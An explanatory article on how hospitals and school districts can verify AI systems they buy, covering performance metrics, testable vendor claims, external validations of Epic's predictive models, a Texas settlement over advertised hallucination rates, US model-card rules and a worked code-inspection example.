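# Verifying AI systems in healthcare and education by code inspection, independent testing and audit

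## What it means to verify an AI system

Verifying an AI system means checking a claim about it with evidence that does not depend on trusting whoever makes the claim. The claim may be small (the software rounds marks to the nearest whole number) or large (the software finds most of the patients who are about to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection). The evidence may come from reading the program, trying it on cases with known answers, or an outside examiner's report. Hospitals, schools and exam authorities need such evidence because they now use systems built by other organisations to make decisions about people, and they often cannot inspect those systems themselves.

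A hospital might buy software that reads each inpatient's electronic record, produces a risk score from 0 to 100, and alerts a nurse when the score is above 60. The hospital knows the accuracy figure in the sales material, but not which entries in the record raise the score, whose patients the maker used to build the software, or whether last month's update changed anything. A school district that buys essay-marking software is in much the same position. The maker reports close agreement with experienced teachers, but the district does not know which teachers, whose essays, or how the software marks students who are still learning English. Both buyers learned nearly everything they know about how well their systems work from the seller.

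The hospital's situation is common. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI (software that classifies patients or gives each a risk score) within their electronic records in 2024. Of those, 80% got at least some of it from the company that supplies their records software. About 82% had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, and 15% did not know whether they had. The hospitals reported these figures themselves, and only about half of the hospitals contacted replied. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* reports that by the next round of the survey, which ran from April to October 2025, more hospitals used software that writes text than software that scores patients.

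### What there is to look at

Source code is the human-readable instructions from which developers build software. A payroll program's code contains all of its rules, so a patient reader can work out what the program will do with any input. A system that learned from examples also has weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the outputs fit the examples, and these determine most of its behaviour. A neural network's code may do little more than multiply and add long lists of numbers. Much of it could be the same whether the network was trained to detect sepsis or to grade essays, so a reader can learn rather little about the system's behaviour from the code alone.

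A closed model is one whose maker withholds the weights, and usually the code and training data too. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, with or without the code and data. Without the training data, an outsider cannot rule out that the model was trained on the same essays used to test it.

An examiner's access to a system can differ from the public's. Black-box access allows someone only to send inputs and see outputs. White-box access also allows them to examine the weights and internal calculations. The maker of a closed model can give an auditor white-box access under contract while its customers have only black-box access, or less if they see only the model's alerts.

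"Black box" is also used more loosely. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes two meanings. A model may be too complicated for any human to comprehend, or it may be proprietary. COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, is secret, but its documentation suggests that people could follow it if the company published it. A large neural network with published weights is open to inspection but too complicated to comprehend. Disclosure doesn't make a model less complicated, so a buyer who demands openness should know whether the obstacle is secrecy or complexity.

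### How well a score performs

Suppose the hospital runs its risk score on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom go on to develop sepsis.

| | Developed sepsis | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 80 of 170, or 47%. Slightly more than half of the alerts a nurse answers are therefore false alarms, even though the system's sensitivity and specificity both look respectable. The same four cells describe a detector that flags essays as machine-written, with pupils who wrote their own essays in the "did not" column.

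PPV depends heavily on how common the condition is. If the same software were used in a hospital where only 20 patients in 1,000 develop sepsis, with the same sensitivity and specificity, it would flag 16 of the 20 cases and 98 of the 980 other patients, and its PPV would drop to 14%. Plain accuracy, the share of all patients the system classifies correctly, is an even worse guide. The software in the table classifies 890 patients correctly, but software that never flagged anybody would classify 900 correctly.

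Makers often quote a different figure, the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The patients in the table form 90,000 pairs of one positive and one negative case. An AUROC of 0.85 would mean the positive case scores higher in 76,500 of them, counting ties as half. The AUROC measures only ranking, so it does not depend on where the hospital sets its alert threshold and does not show how many alerts the nurses will get. It can also be lower on new patients. Outsiders measured 0.63 for a sepsis model from the records company Epic. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, a 2026 paper on evaluation, describes this as far below the advertised performance.

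### Three questions inside "does it work?"

A hospital that asks whether its score works may have any of these in mind:

- Does the software calculate what its maker says it calculates?
- Does the result measure what matters?
- Is the system in use the one that somebody checked?

Verifying the calculation means checking that the program computes its score as its maker describes. If the maker states that the sepsis score ignores the patient's insurer, that claim is either true or false. Some failures are mundane, such as a program reading a Fahrenheit temperature as Celsius. Data entry errors can also make a score wrong even when the formula is exactly as described. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person, and Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain an error (about 73% if the errors are independent).

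Software can also calculate exactly what its maker says it does and still measure the wrong thing. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a neural network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 on some 1,850 ID photos to separate "criminals" from "non-criminals" by face. Its AUROC was 0.954. Durán takes this to mean that the network classified about 95% of the faces correctly, but AUROC measures how well the network ranks faces, not the share it classifies correctly. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on random labels, accuracy fell to 48%, no better than chance, which suggests the original network had picked up some real difference between the two sets of photos. But a person's face doesn't justify believing that they are a criminal, and Durán's point is that a higher score would not help. Less sensational cases are harder to spot. A sepsis score might mostly pick out patients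 whose doctors already suspect sepsis, because the record includes the tests those doctors ordered. An essay marker might mostly track length. Either could still agree closely with the answers used to test it.

Verifying an AI system includes confirming that the system in use is the one that was checked. The maker can retrain the weights, move the threshold or swap the model without changing the interface. If that happens after a hospital tests the system in March, the test results describe software that is no longer running. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) uses the term "update opacity" for cases where users cannot understand how or why an update has changed a system's behaviour. A buyer with black-box access may not know that there was an update.

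### Four sources of evidence

Developer assurance is any statement by the maker about how the system performs or behaves, from a figure in sales material to a technical report. Code inspection means reading the source code, and examining the model's weights if they are available. In independent testing, someone other than the maker runs the system on cases with known answers. The most useful form of this testing is external validation, which measures performance on people and places whose data were not used to build the model. An audit is a structured examination of a system, its maker or its use against stated criteria, by someone other than the maker.

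| | Calculates what the maker says? | Measures what matters? | Same system as the one checked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer assurance | Supplies the claim | Supplies figures to check | Supplies a version number |
| Code inspection | Yes for written rules, in part for learned weights | No | Only with proof that the running copy came from that code |
| Independent testing | Can refute the claim, cannot prove it | Yes, if the cases and the answer key are sound | On the day of the test |
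| Audit | As far as the auditor's access reaches | If the criteria cover it | If the auditor examines the update records |

A developer's assurances about its own system have some value, but they cannot replace a separate check. A developer that publishes a precise figure tells the hospital what to test and takes the risk that somebody will show the figure to be wrong.

Inspection and testing have different limits. A reader of the code can confirm that the score adds 12 points for a raised heart rate, but checking whether patients with raised heart rates in this hospital develop sepsis requires data from patients. Testing can show that a description of the system is false, but it can't prove that one is true. To check the statement about insurers, a tester changes only the insurer on a record and sees whether the score changes. If it changes even once, the statement is false, but if it stays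 the same on 1,000 records, it could still change on the next.

An audit is mostly a way to apply these other methods properly, with written criteria and a named auditor responsible for the report. It is only as good as the evidence the auditor examines, so an audit based solely on the developer's documents provides no more assurance than the developer's own claims.

### Why the developer's word is not enough

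People often buy software on the seller's word without coming to harm, mainly because they can stop using it if it works badly. Patients and pupils rarely have that choice. Patients who arrive by ambulance don't choose the software that scores their risk of sepsis, and teachers in Houston had to go to court over ratings from a formula that its vendor kept secret.

Users are also slow to notice that a system is failing them, because its errors are scattered. The software in the first table misses 20 patients in 1,000. If those patients are spread over 40 doctors, there is one missed patient for every two doctors, and neither doctor has much reason to blame the score, since some patients deteriorate even with the best care. A pupil who gets a 3 where a teacher would have given a 4 sees only that mark and has nothing to compare it with. Only someone who collects the cases can see the pattern,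 and normally nobody has that job.

The company that makes an AI system benefits when the system tests well. Rudin describes a conflict of responsibility, in which companies profit from such models but are not necessarily held responsible for individual predictions. A mistyped entry can keep someone in prison for extra years while the company loses nothing. Even an honest company can publish a flattering result if it tests its risk score at the hospitals where it developed the score.

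In a September 2025 essay on openness and verifiability, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued that without those two properties people fall back on asking who built a thing. A hospital might then accept a score because it comes from the firm that already runs its records, without learning anything about the score itself. The survey figures from Chang and colleagues are compatible with this. They found predictive AI in 90% of the hospitals that use the market-leading records company, against 50% of the rest, though convenience and hospital size could explain much of that gap.

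The argument seems right about what happens but a little unfair to the people who do it. The builder's name does count as weak evidence, since a firm with a long record and a lot to lose has some reason to be careful. Openness only makes checking possible. Somebody still needs the skill and time to do it, and *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that well-resourced US health systems evaluate their models considerably more often than rural and critical-access hospitals do. A small rural hospital with a model's complete weights but no statistician will go back to asking who built the model. At best it will ask who checked it, which is a better question, but it will still have to take the answer on trust.

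### Whether trust requires understanding

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that in medicine, good test results are usually enough, even if nobody can explain why a system gives the answers it does. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. Plausible theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because a theory of breast cancer implied that removing more tissue would prevent recurrence, until trials showed the theory to be false. To London, a blanket preference for simpler models, even when they are less accurate, would be a "lethal prejudice". He would judge a system by its tested accuracy against the alternatives, restrict it to the task it was tested on, and keep measuring it after it goes into use.

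London addresses a case that is awkward for this view. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as being at lower risk than others. This was true in the records, because hospitals had been sending asthmatics straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept them alive. A hospital that used the score to decide who could safely go home might have killed some of them. London replies that the network accurately predicted who dies under the usual care, and that the danger lies in using it to predict who would die without that care. London is right, but the network would still have passed a test on past records. To see the danger, somebody had to notice that asthma lowered the predicted risk, which requires either a model that people can read or a tester who happens to think of asthma. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, a reply to the charge of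 lethal prejudice, adds the practical point that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, which cannot save patients if doctors ignore it.

Rudin argues that developers should build an interpretable model from the start instead of keeping a black box and adding a second model to explain it. Such an explanation must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the black box, the black box would be unnecessary. Rudin also holds that interpretability usually doesn't reduce accuracy when the data are structured, meaning tables of meaningful entries such as age or a blood result. For example, one model predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors, and otherwise predicts none. On data from Broward County, Florida, those three rules had true and false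 positive rates similar to those of COMPAS. Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs as well, or, more mildly, that anyone who introduces a black box should have to report how well interpretable methods perform.

The argument is strong for a sepsis score that draws on heart rates and laboratory values, and a hospital can act on the milder proposal without waiting for a law by putting the question to the seller. The argument is less useful to the school district, because an essay is unstructured text rather than a table of meaningful entries. Rudin grants that in computer vision, which also uses unstructured data, deep learning brought major gains and interpretability is much harder to define. Readable rules also need testing. Anyone can follow the three rules about arrests, but the evidence that they are as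 good as COMPAS comes from comparing error rates.

London relies on tested accuracy without saying much about what else might show that a system is reliable. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer an answer under the name of computational reliabilism. A doctor is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time, whether or not the doctor can follow the process. They take over four indicators of such reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

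- verification and validation, here in the engineer's narrower sense of comparing results with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which asks whether a result is an artefact of the way somebody built the model
- a history of successful and unsuccessful use
- expert knowledge

They also argue against relying on explanation tools, because a program that displays the inner workings of a black box is itself a program that somebody has to trust. They distinguish believing a prediction from acting on it. If two doctors are told that a preterm baby is at raised risk of sepsis, one may give antibiotics at once while the other waits for symptoms because of the side effects, and the data can support either decision.

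Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out an inconsistency in Durán and Jongsma's paper, whose abstract says that reliabilism does not require transparency, while a later passage calls transparency necessary, though not sufficient. Their more serious objection is that a reliable algorithm may not stay reliable. They imagine an algorithm that correctly treats a postcode near a toxic factory as a sign of severe cancer. Five years later the factory shuts and the extra risk disappears, but the algorithm may go on overrating the severity of cancers in people from that postcode, some of whom then have unnecessary surgery. Nobody can tell from a single patient that the operation was unnecessary, and Véliz and colleagues think that only randomised trials would reveal it. Reliability also varies by place. Durán and Jongsma themselves say that Watson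 for Oncology, a cancer-treatment adviser, was not equally reliable in New York and in Copenhagen. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* adds that whether a doctor or a system is more reliable can depend on whether they are compared across the whole population, in one community or among patients with one disease.

None of this refutes the idea that demonstrated reliability can justify belief. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), a later statement of the idea, claims only that reliability gives "defeasible" reasons to use an output, meaning ones that further evidence can overturn. Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed the arguments on both sides and found a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical systems that lack an explanation.

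The philosophers mostly don't discuss who holds the evidence. Durán and Jongsma describe verification and validation as ways to build and measure the developer's confidence in the system. If the model is closed, the developer likely also has the robustness analyses and much of the history of failures. A hospital that accepts those indicators second-hand has a good theory of why reliable systems deserve belief, but it has only the developer's word that this system is reliable.

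## Turning a developer's assurance into a claim that can be tested

A hospital that has only the developer's word for a sepsis score can start by rewriting the developer's claim so that it can be tested. A claim is testable when buyer and seller can agree, before anyone runs the test, which results would count against it. Suppose the sales material promises that the software "detects sepsis early with industry-leading accuracy". No test could show this to be false. If the software missed half of the cases, the seller could reply that its competitors miss more. If the alerts came after doctors had started treatment, the seller could reply that they still came before the laboratory results.

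A developer might tell a school district that its essay-marking software is "as reliable as an experienced teacher". That gives the district a comparison, but experienced teachers often give the same essay different marks, and how often depends on the essays and the marking scale. Two teachers who choose between pass and fail will agree far more often than two who choose among six grades, so the same software could match a teacher on 95% of essays in one test and 60% in another.

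### Seven things to pin down

The table rewrites both claims. The figures and version numbers are made up.

| | What to ask | Sepsis score | Essay marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Whose cases count? | Every adult on this hospital's general wards | Every eighth-grade argument essay in the district, including those by pupils still learning English |
| Outcome definition | What is the right answer? | Two doctors, who cannot see the score, find infection with new organ failure in the chart | The mark from an experienced teacher who cannot see the software's mark |
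| Threshold | When does the software count as right? | It scored the patient above 60 at least three hours before the first antibiotic | It gave exactly the same mark on a six-point scale |
| Comparator | Compared with what? | The nurses' existing checklist, at the same number of alerts | A second experienced teacher |
| Version | Which software? | 4.2, with this hospital's settings | 7.0 |
| Date | Cases from when? | January to June 2026 | Spring 2026 |
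| Margin of error | How exact is the result? | 80% of cases, give or take 8 points | 70% of essays, give or take 4.5 points |

The clinical claim is that version 4.2, set to alert above 60, flags at least 80% of the adults on these wards who developed sepsis in the first half of 2026, at least three hours before their first antibiotic, and that the nurses' checklist finds fewer of them for the same number of alerts. The school claim is that version 7.0 gives the same mark as an experienced teacher on at least 70% of the district's eighth-grade essays from spring 2026, and that a second teacher does no better. Both claims are worded so that a test could show them to be false.

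If a test finds a share p in n cases, the standard formula gives a 95% margin of error of about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 sepsis cases and a sensitivity of 80%, that is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 8 points. Only patients with sepsis count towards n here, so a hospital where 10% of patients develop sepsis must follow 1,000 patients to reach that margin and 4,000 to halve it. In a school test, 400 essays give a margin of 4.5 points. If only 50 of those essays are by pupils learning English, the margin for that group is about 13 points, and the test would detect only a very large difference in how the software treats them.

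The two sides also need to settle who carries the burden of proof before the results are in. With 100 sepsis cases, the hospital could reject the claim of 80% only if the result is clearly below it, which by the same formula means 71 cases or fewer. Or it could accept the claim only if the result is clearly above 80%, which means 87 or more. A result from 72 to 86 is compatible with the claim but doesn't establish it, so the developer would pass under the first rule and fail under the second.

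A developer may reasonably refuse to promise 80% in a hospital where nobody has run its software. It can still state the same seven things about the hospitals where it did test, and the buyer can then compare those hospitals with its own.

### How Epic's figures compared with independent ones

Independent studies now provide good evidence for checking one large developer's performance figures. Epic, whose records software has about 41% of the US inpatient market, also offers its customers predictive models that it trained on data from a few hospitals. It lists the models' AUROCs in briefs that only people at customer institutions can open. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) compares those figures with the published external validations. The team, based at Northwell Health in New York, searched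 for peer-reviewed studies from January 2018 to August 2025 and found 22, covering over 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. They could pool results for the five models that had more than one study.

| Model predicts | Epic's AUROC | Epic's test sites | Pooled independent AUROC | Independent studies (separate results) | Lowest and highest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 0.76 to 0.83 | 3 | 0.65 | 3 (11) | 0.54, 0.72 |
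| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 1 | 0.70 | 5 (7) | 0.51, 0.76 |
| Death within about a year (end of life) | 0.89 | 3 | 0.76 | 3 (3) | 0.71, 0.82 |
| Missed appointments (no-show) | 0.77 | Not given | 0.62 | 2 (2) | 0.58, 0.65 |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 3 | 0.79 | 7 (15) | 0.63, 0.85 |

The gap for sepsis is hard to dismiss, because even the best of the 11 independent results falls below the 95% confidence interval Epic gave. However, the evidence comes from fewer places than the 11 results suggest, since two are from the University of Michigan and the other nine are from hospitals in a single network.

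The evidence against Epic's claim for its readmission model is weak. Patel and colleagues list the model, along with those for sepsis and end of life, as one of three for which Epic's interval does not overlap with theirs. But their interval runs from 0.68 to 0.73 and Epic's from 0.73 to 0.74, so any gap is too small to show at two decimals. Their pooled figure also includes a Swiss hospital, a group of cancer patients, and 467 people receiving antibiotics outside hospital, for whom the model did little better than guessing. For general inpatients at three Duke hospitals and in Denver, the AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.76, which is consistent with Epic's figure of 0.73.

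The pooled end-of-life AUROC of 0.76 also needs to be read with care, because two of the three studies behind it covered only cancer patients. Their risk of dying varies less than the general population's, which makes them harder to rank. The remaining study, of 215,731 adults aged 65 or over, had an AUROC of 0.82, well below 0.89 but much better than the pooled figure. The no-show figure is based on two studies, one of them with only 1,406 patients, all living with HIV.

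Epic's figures for the deterioration index and for a model of deaths in intensive care both held up almost exactly. For the intensive care model, Epic reported an AUROC of 0.90 and a single study at the Mayo Clinic found 0.89. A hospital therefore can't correct for optimism by subtracting a tenth from whatever the developer reports. Some of the figures were sound and some were badly wrong for other hospitals, and a buyer couldn't have told which were which from the AUROCs alone.

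A hospital also cannot assume that a model will match its pooled average there. For all five models, Patel and colleagues found that at least 93% of the variation between results reflected real differences rather than chance (the I² statistic). The interval around the pooled sepsis figure, 0.61 to 0.70, describes the average hospital, and five of the 11 results lie outside it. Even the deterioration index, which looks dependable in the table, ranged from 0.63 among 500 patients with COVID-19 to 0.85 in one surgical population. Patel and colleagues also warn that researchers who find poor performance may be less likely to publish it, so the true averages may be somewhat lower.

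TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* includes Epic's reply. A spokesperson said that the studies mostly examined first-generation models, that each hospital can adapt the current sepsis model to its local patients, and that researchers had independently validated that model at four health systems and published the results in 2026. Epic added that it already advises customers to validate and customise its models locally.

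The reply is a fair warning against applying the old results to the new model, but it doesn't explain the gap for sepsis, because Epic's range of 0.76 to 0.83 also describes version 1. For adapting version 2 of the sepsis model, Epic recommends at least 35,000 hospital or emergency encounters, which a small hospital may need years to accumulate. Each adapted model is also unique to its hospital, so good results from four other health systems are weaker evidence about it than they would be about a model that is the same everywhere.

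### How an honest figure can mislead

All of this could have happened without anyone at Epic being dishonest. Patel and colleagues suggest that the models may have fitted quirks of the development data, that the patients differed, that performance drifted over time, or that hospitals used different alert thresholds. The AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so different thresholds could affect it only indirectly, for instance if alerts changed who got treated. The other three are common problems even for developers that test carefully on the data they have.

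A narrow margin of error can hide the fact that a model was tested at only a few sites. Epic's readmission interval, 0.73 to 0.74, comes from one site. With enough patients, chance error at that site shrinks almost to nothing, but the interval doesn't measure how the model would perform at another hospital, where doctors may record diagnoses differently or discharge people sooner.

The way a developer defines the outcome can raise the reported sensitivity even when nobody falsifies data. Suppose that in the hospital where 100 patients develop sepsis and the software flags 80, billing staff enter a sepsis code for only 60 of the 100, mostly the obvious cases. The software flags 54 of those 60 and 26 of the other 40. A developer that defines sepsis by billing code will report a sensitivity of 90%, while a doctor who reads the charts will find 80%. Developers have an honest reason to use billing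 codes, because the codes are already in the database and chart review takes a doctor's time.

Excluded cases work in much the same way. Suppose an essay marker returns "unable to score" for 100 of 1,000 essays because they are very short or oddly formatted, and matches the teacher on 720 of the remaining 900. The developer can truthfully report 80% agreement, but the district has to give all 1,000 pupils a mark, and the software matches the teacher for only 72% of them. If pupils learning English wrote most of the 100, the reported figure also leaves out many of the pupils the district was most worried about. The words "every essay" in the population row of the table are there to prevent this. The developer should have to report how many cases it dropped and why.

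A developer can also report an accurate figure that doesn't address the buyer's question. Epic's deterioration index had an AUROC of 0.80 across seven Yale New Haven hospitals, exactly as Epic reported. At a threshold of 41, it caught half of the patients who deteriorated, and 6% of its alerts were correct, or about 16 false alarms for each true one. Raising the threshold to 54 cut this to about six false alarms, but the index then caught only 24% of the patients. The AUROC is the same at both thresholds, and whether either is worth using depends on what a nurse does when an alert arrives and how long that takes.

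Even when the threshold is stated, a system's performance can vary between patient groups. At a threshold of 45, the end-of-life index had a sensitivity of 63% and a specificity of 70% among patients with metastatic cancer, but 23% and 98% among older adults in general. A hospital that copied a cancer centre's threshold for its older patients in general would miss more than three-quarters of the deaths it hoped to anticipate. Patel and colleagues conclude that each institution should set its own threshold according to the benefits and harms of its own use.

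### Claims that errors almost never happen

Makers of software that writes text often advertise an error rate close to zero instead of an AUROC. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. A hallucination is an incorrect or misleading output. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company also claimed a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, the same number written as a percentage.

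In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with the company. The state's press release describes the metrics as "likely inaccurate" and states that they may have deceived hospitals about the products' accuracy and safety. At least four major Texas hospitals had been supplying patient data to Pieces in real time. The company disputed this account. Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces denied any wrongdoing, stood by its error rate, and described the agreement as an assurance of voluntary compliance with no financial settlement. The agreement therefore doesn't establish what the true rate was. (The Federal Trade Commission brought a case over another advertised accuracy figure in 2025, against Workado, a seller of AI-text detectors.)

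A buyer can still work out what it would take to support such a claim. Let p be the true chance of a severe error in any one summary. The chance that a summary is free of severe errors is 1 − p, and if the summaries are independent, the chance that n of them are all free of severe errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Now suppose a reviewer checks n summaries and finds nothing wrong. To see how high p could plausibly be, find the value at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

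(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n independent cases produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Testing 100 cases without a failure therefore shows only that the rate is below about 3%, and testing 1,000 shows that it is below about 0.3%. To show that the rate of severe errors is below 1 in 100,000, a reviewer needs about 300,000 cases without one. If one severe error occurs, the upper bound becomes about 4.74/n, so the reviewer would need about 474,000 cases with no other severe errors.

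Pieces had enough material for such a test. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company had announced more than 5.4 million inpatient summaries, 18 times the 300,000 needed. But somebody would have to compare each summary with the patient's record. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person. A developer could use software for a first pass, but the measured error rate would then depend on how many errors the software missed. Counting complaints from doctors would take even less work, but it would count only the errors that busy doctors notice and report.

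The rule also assumes that the reviewer catches every failure. If reviewers spot only half of the severe errors, finding none in 300,000 summaries supports only the claim that the rate is below 1 in 50,000. It also assumes that the summaries are independent. Suppose the 300,000 are ten daily summaries for each of 30,000 patients, and the software copies most of its text forward from one day to the next. A mistaken allergy on Monday will still be there on Friday, so each patient's ten summaries provide little more evidence than one. In the worst case, the effective sample size is 30,000, which supports only the claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

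The claim also needs a clear unit, because "less than 1 per 100,000" could refer to summaries, sentences or individual facts. If a summary contains 20 facts and the rate applies to facts, up to 1 summary in 5,000 could contain a severe error. Over 5.4 million summaries, that would be up to about 1,080 with a severe error, compared with up to 54 if the rate applies to whole summaries. The buyer would also need to know what makes an error "severe", and whether the company counted errors in the software's first draft or only those that remained after someone had corrected it.

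A claim like this is much easier to refute than to support. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, a hospital that checks 1,000 summaries has about a 1% chance of finding even one severe error. Finding one would mean that either the hospital was very unlucky or the claim is wrong, and finding a second would leave little doubt that it is wrong. Finding none is what the hospital should expect if the claim is true, but it would also happen most of the time if the rate were 1 in 5,000. A hospital that can check only 1,000 summaries therefore can't confirm the advertised rate. It should instead ask whether it could accept a rate of 1 in 333, because a clean result would rule out only rates higher than that.

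The settlement did not require Pieces to prove its error rate. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024), its main term is clear and conspicuous disclosure of such metrics. Singer, Hutnik and colleagues (2024), in *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, note that the agreement ends automatically after five years and suggest that buyers can use its terms as questions for other sellers. That may be its most useful effect outside Texas, since a hospital can ask how a company calculated an error rate without waiting for a prosecutor to investigate.

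### What US rules require developers to disclose

A recent US federal rule gives hospitals answers to some of these questions about predictive models. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the health department, certifies electronic records software, and hospitals rely on that certification to take part in certain Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, developers of certified software that includes a predictive tool have had to give users 31 "source attributes", a set of facts about the tool that people often call a model card. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that developers must state in plain language who developed and funded the tool, what its intended and out-of-scope uses are, and what data it was trained and tested on. They must also describe its known risks, how they validated it, how well it performs and how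 it will be maintained.

A hospital with this information could fill in much of the template for itself, though the attributes were still the developer's own statements. ONC's *Decision support interventions* explains that the disclosure duty covers only predictive tools that a developer supplies as part of a certified product, so a tool the hospital bought separately could fall outside it. Mondaq's *ONC final rule on health data technology and interoperability focuses on AI* adds that developers owed some of the attributes only "if and when" the information existed. A company that had never tested its tool in an outside hospital might therefore have had little to disclose about such tests.

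The duty is about to end. ONC proposed to drop it in a deregulatory rule known as HTI-5, which would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revised seven. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC justified cutting the model cards by citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. The final rule, released on October 26, 2026, removes only 14 criteria. But *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that it removes the model-card requirements completely, together with the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools and keep the information up to date. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a November 2026 report from GAO, Congress's audit office, gives the effective date as December 28, 2026. The old duties still formally apply in early December, but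 a hospital that signs a contract now should not count on them.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the change, reports ONC's reasoning that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the cards' real readers are the hospital staff who choose, buy and oversee software. The commenters have the stronger argument. If doctors don't read about training data while treating patients, it can be taken off their screens and still be given to the committee that decides whether to buy the tool. The FDA's review of medical devices is only a partial substitute for the cards, because it doesn't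 cover many of these tools.

A hospital can still get the information by contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into the purchase agreement and requiring them again with every model update. It would also help to require the parts of a testable claim that a general description can leave vague, above all the threshold behind each performance figure, the number of sites, and the cases the developer excluded. Large health systems can probably insist on such terms. A rural hospital that buys whatever its records company offers has less bargaining power, so a contract may not get it the information that the federal rule required. The rule never applied to software for schools, so a district that wants to know whose essays a marking system was trained on has to ask before it signs a contract.

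## Inspecting source code, and what an open release adds

A contract can also give the buyer the right to have somebody read the program, which the federal model cards never offered. Sellers often refuse because their code is a trade secret. Rowe and Prior (2022), writing about government purchases of algorithms, propose contract terms that protect such secrets while permitting limited disclosure, so a seller can let an expert inspect the code without publishing it. The buyer then has to tell the expert what to do, because an expert without instructions may spend the whole budget on code that has no effect on the score.

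### An inspection in order

An inspection of the hospital's sepsis software might go like this:

1. Obtain the exact version that the hospital runs, with its settings and the other software it depends on. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016), in *Accountable Algorithms*, warn that the same line of code can mean something radically different with another version of one of those dependencies.
2. Build the program from the source code. If the build fails because a file is missing, the seller has not handed over everything.
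3. Trace one patient's record from the moment it enters the program to the final score, and write down each number that changes on the way.
4. Check how the program handles units, missing values and thresholds.
5. Run automated analysis tools, which search the code for known kinds of mistake and list the places where the program treats some inputs differently from others.
6. Reproduce a known output. If the hospital's log shows that a patient scored 74 at nine o'clock on 3 March, the inspector's copy should give 74 for the same record.

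A hospital with little money should still insist on checking that the inspected code reproduces scores its own system has already produced. If the scores don't match, the inspector has been working with different code, settings or data from those the hospital uses. If they match on a few dozen records, the code is probably the right version, although this doesn't prove that the running copy was built from it.

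### A missing value read as zero

Suppose the inspector finds this in the part of the program that calculates the score:

```
score = 20
if heart_rate > 100:          score = score + 12
if temperature_c > 38.3:      score = score + 14
if systolic_pressure < 100:   score = score + 13

lactate = the value in the record, or 0 if there is none
if lactate > 2.0:             score = score + 15

if score > 60:                alert the nurse
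```

Lactate builds up in the blood when the body's tissues are short of oxygen, and doctors often measure it when they suspect sepsis. For a patient with a heart rate of 118, a temperature of 38.9°C and a systolic blood pressure of 92, the first four lines give 20 + 12 + 14 + 13 = 59. If the laboratory has reported a lactate of 3.1, the score rises to 74 and the nurse gets an alert. If nobody has ordered the test, the program treats lactate as zero, which is healthier than any real result, and the score stays at 59.

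The code also shows that no patient can score more than 59 without the lactate points, so a patient whose lactate hasn't been measured will never trigger an alert, however ill they are. A reader can establish this for every possible patient in a minute by adding up the points in the code, which no amount of testing could do. The software would alert nurses only to patients whose doctors had already thought of ordering the test.

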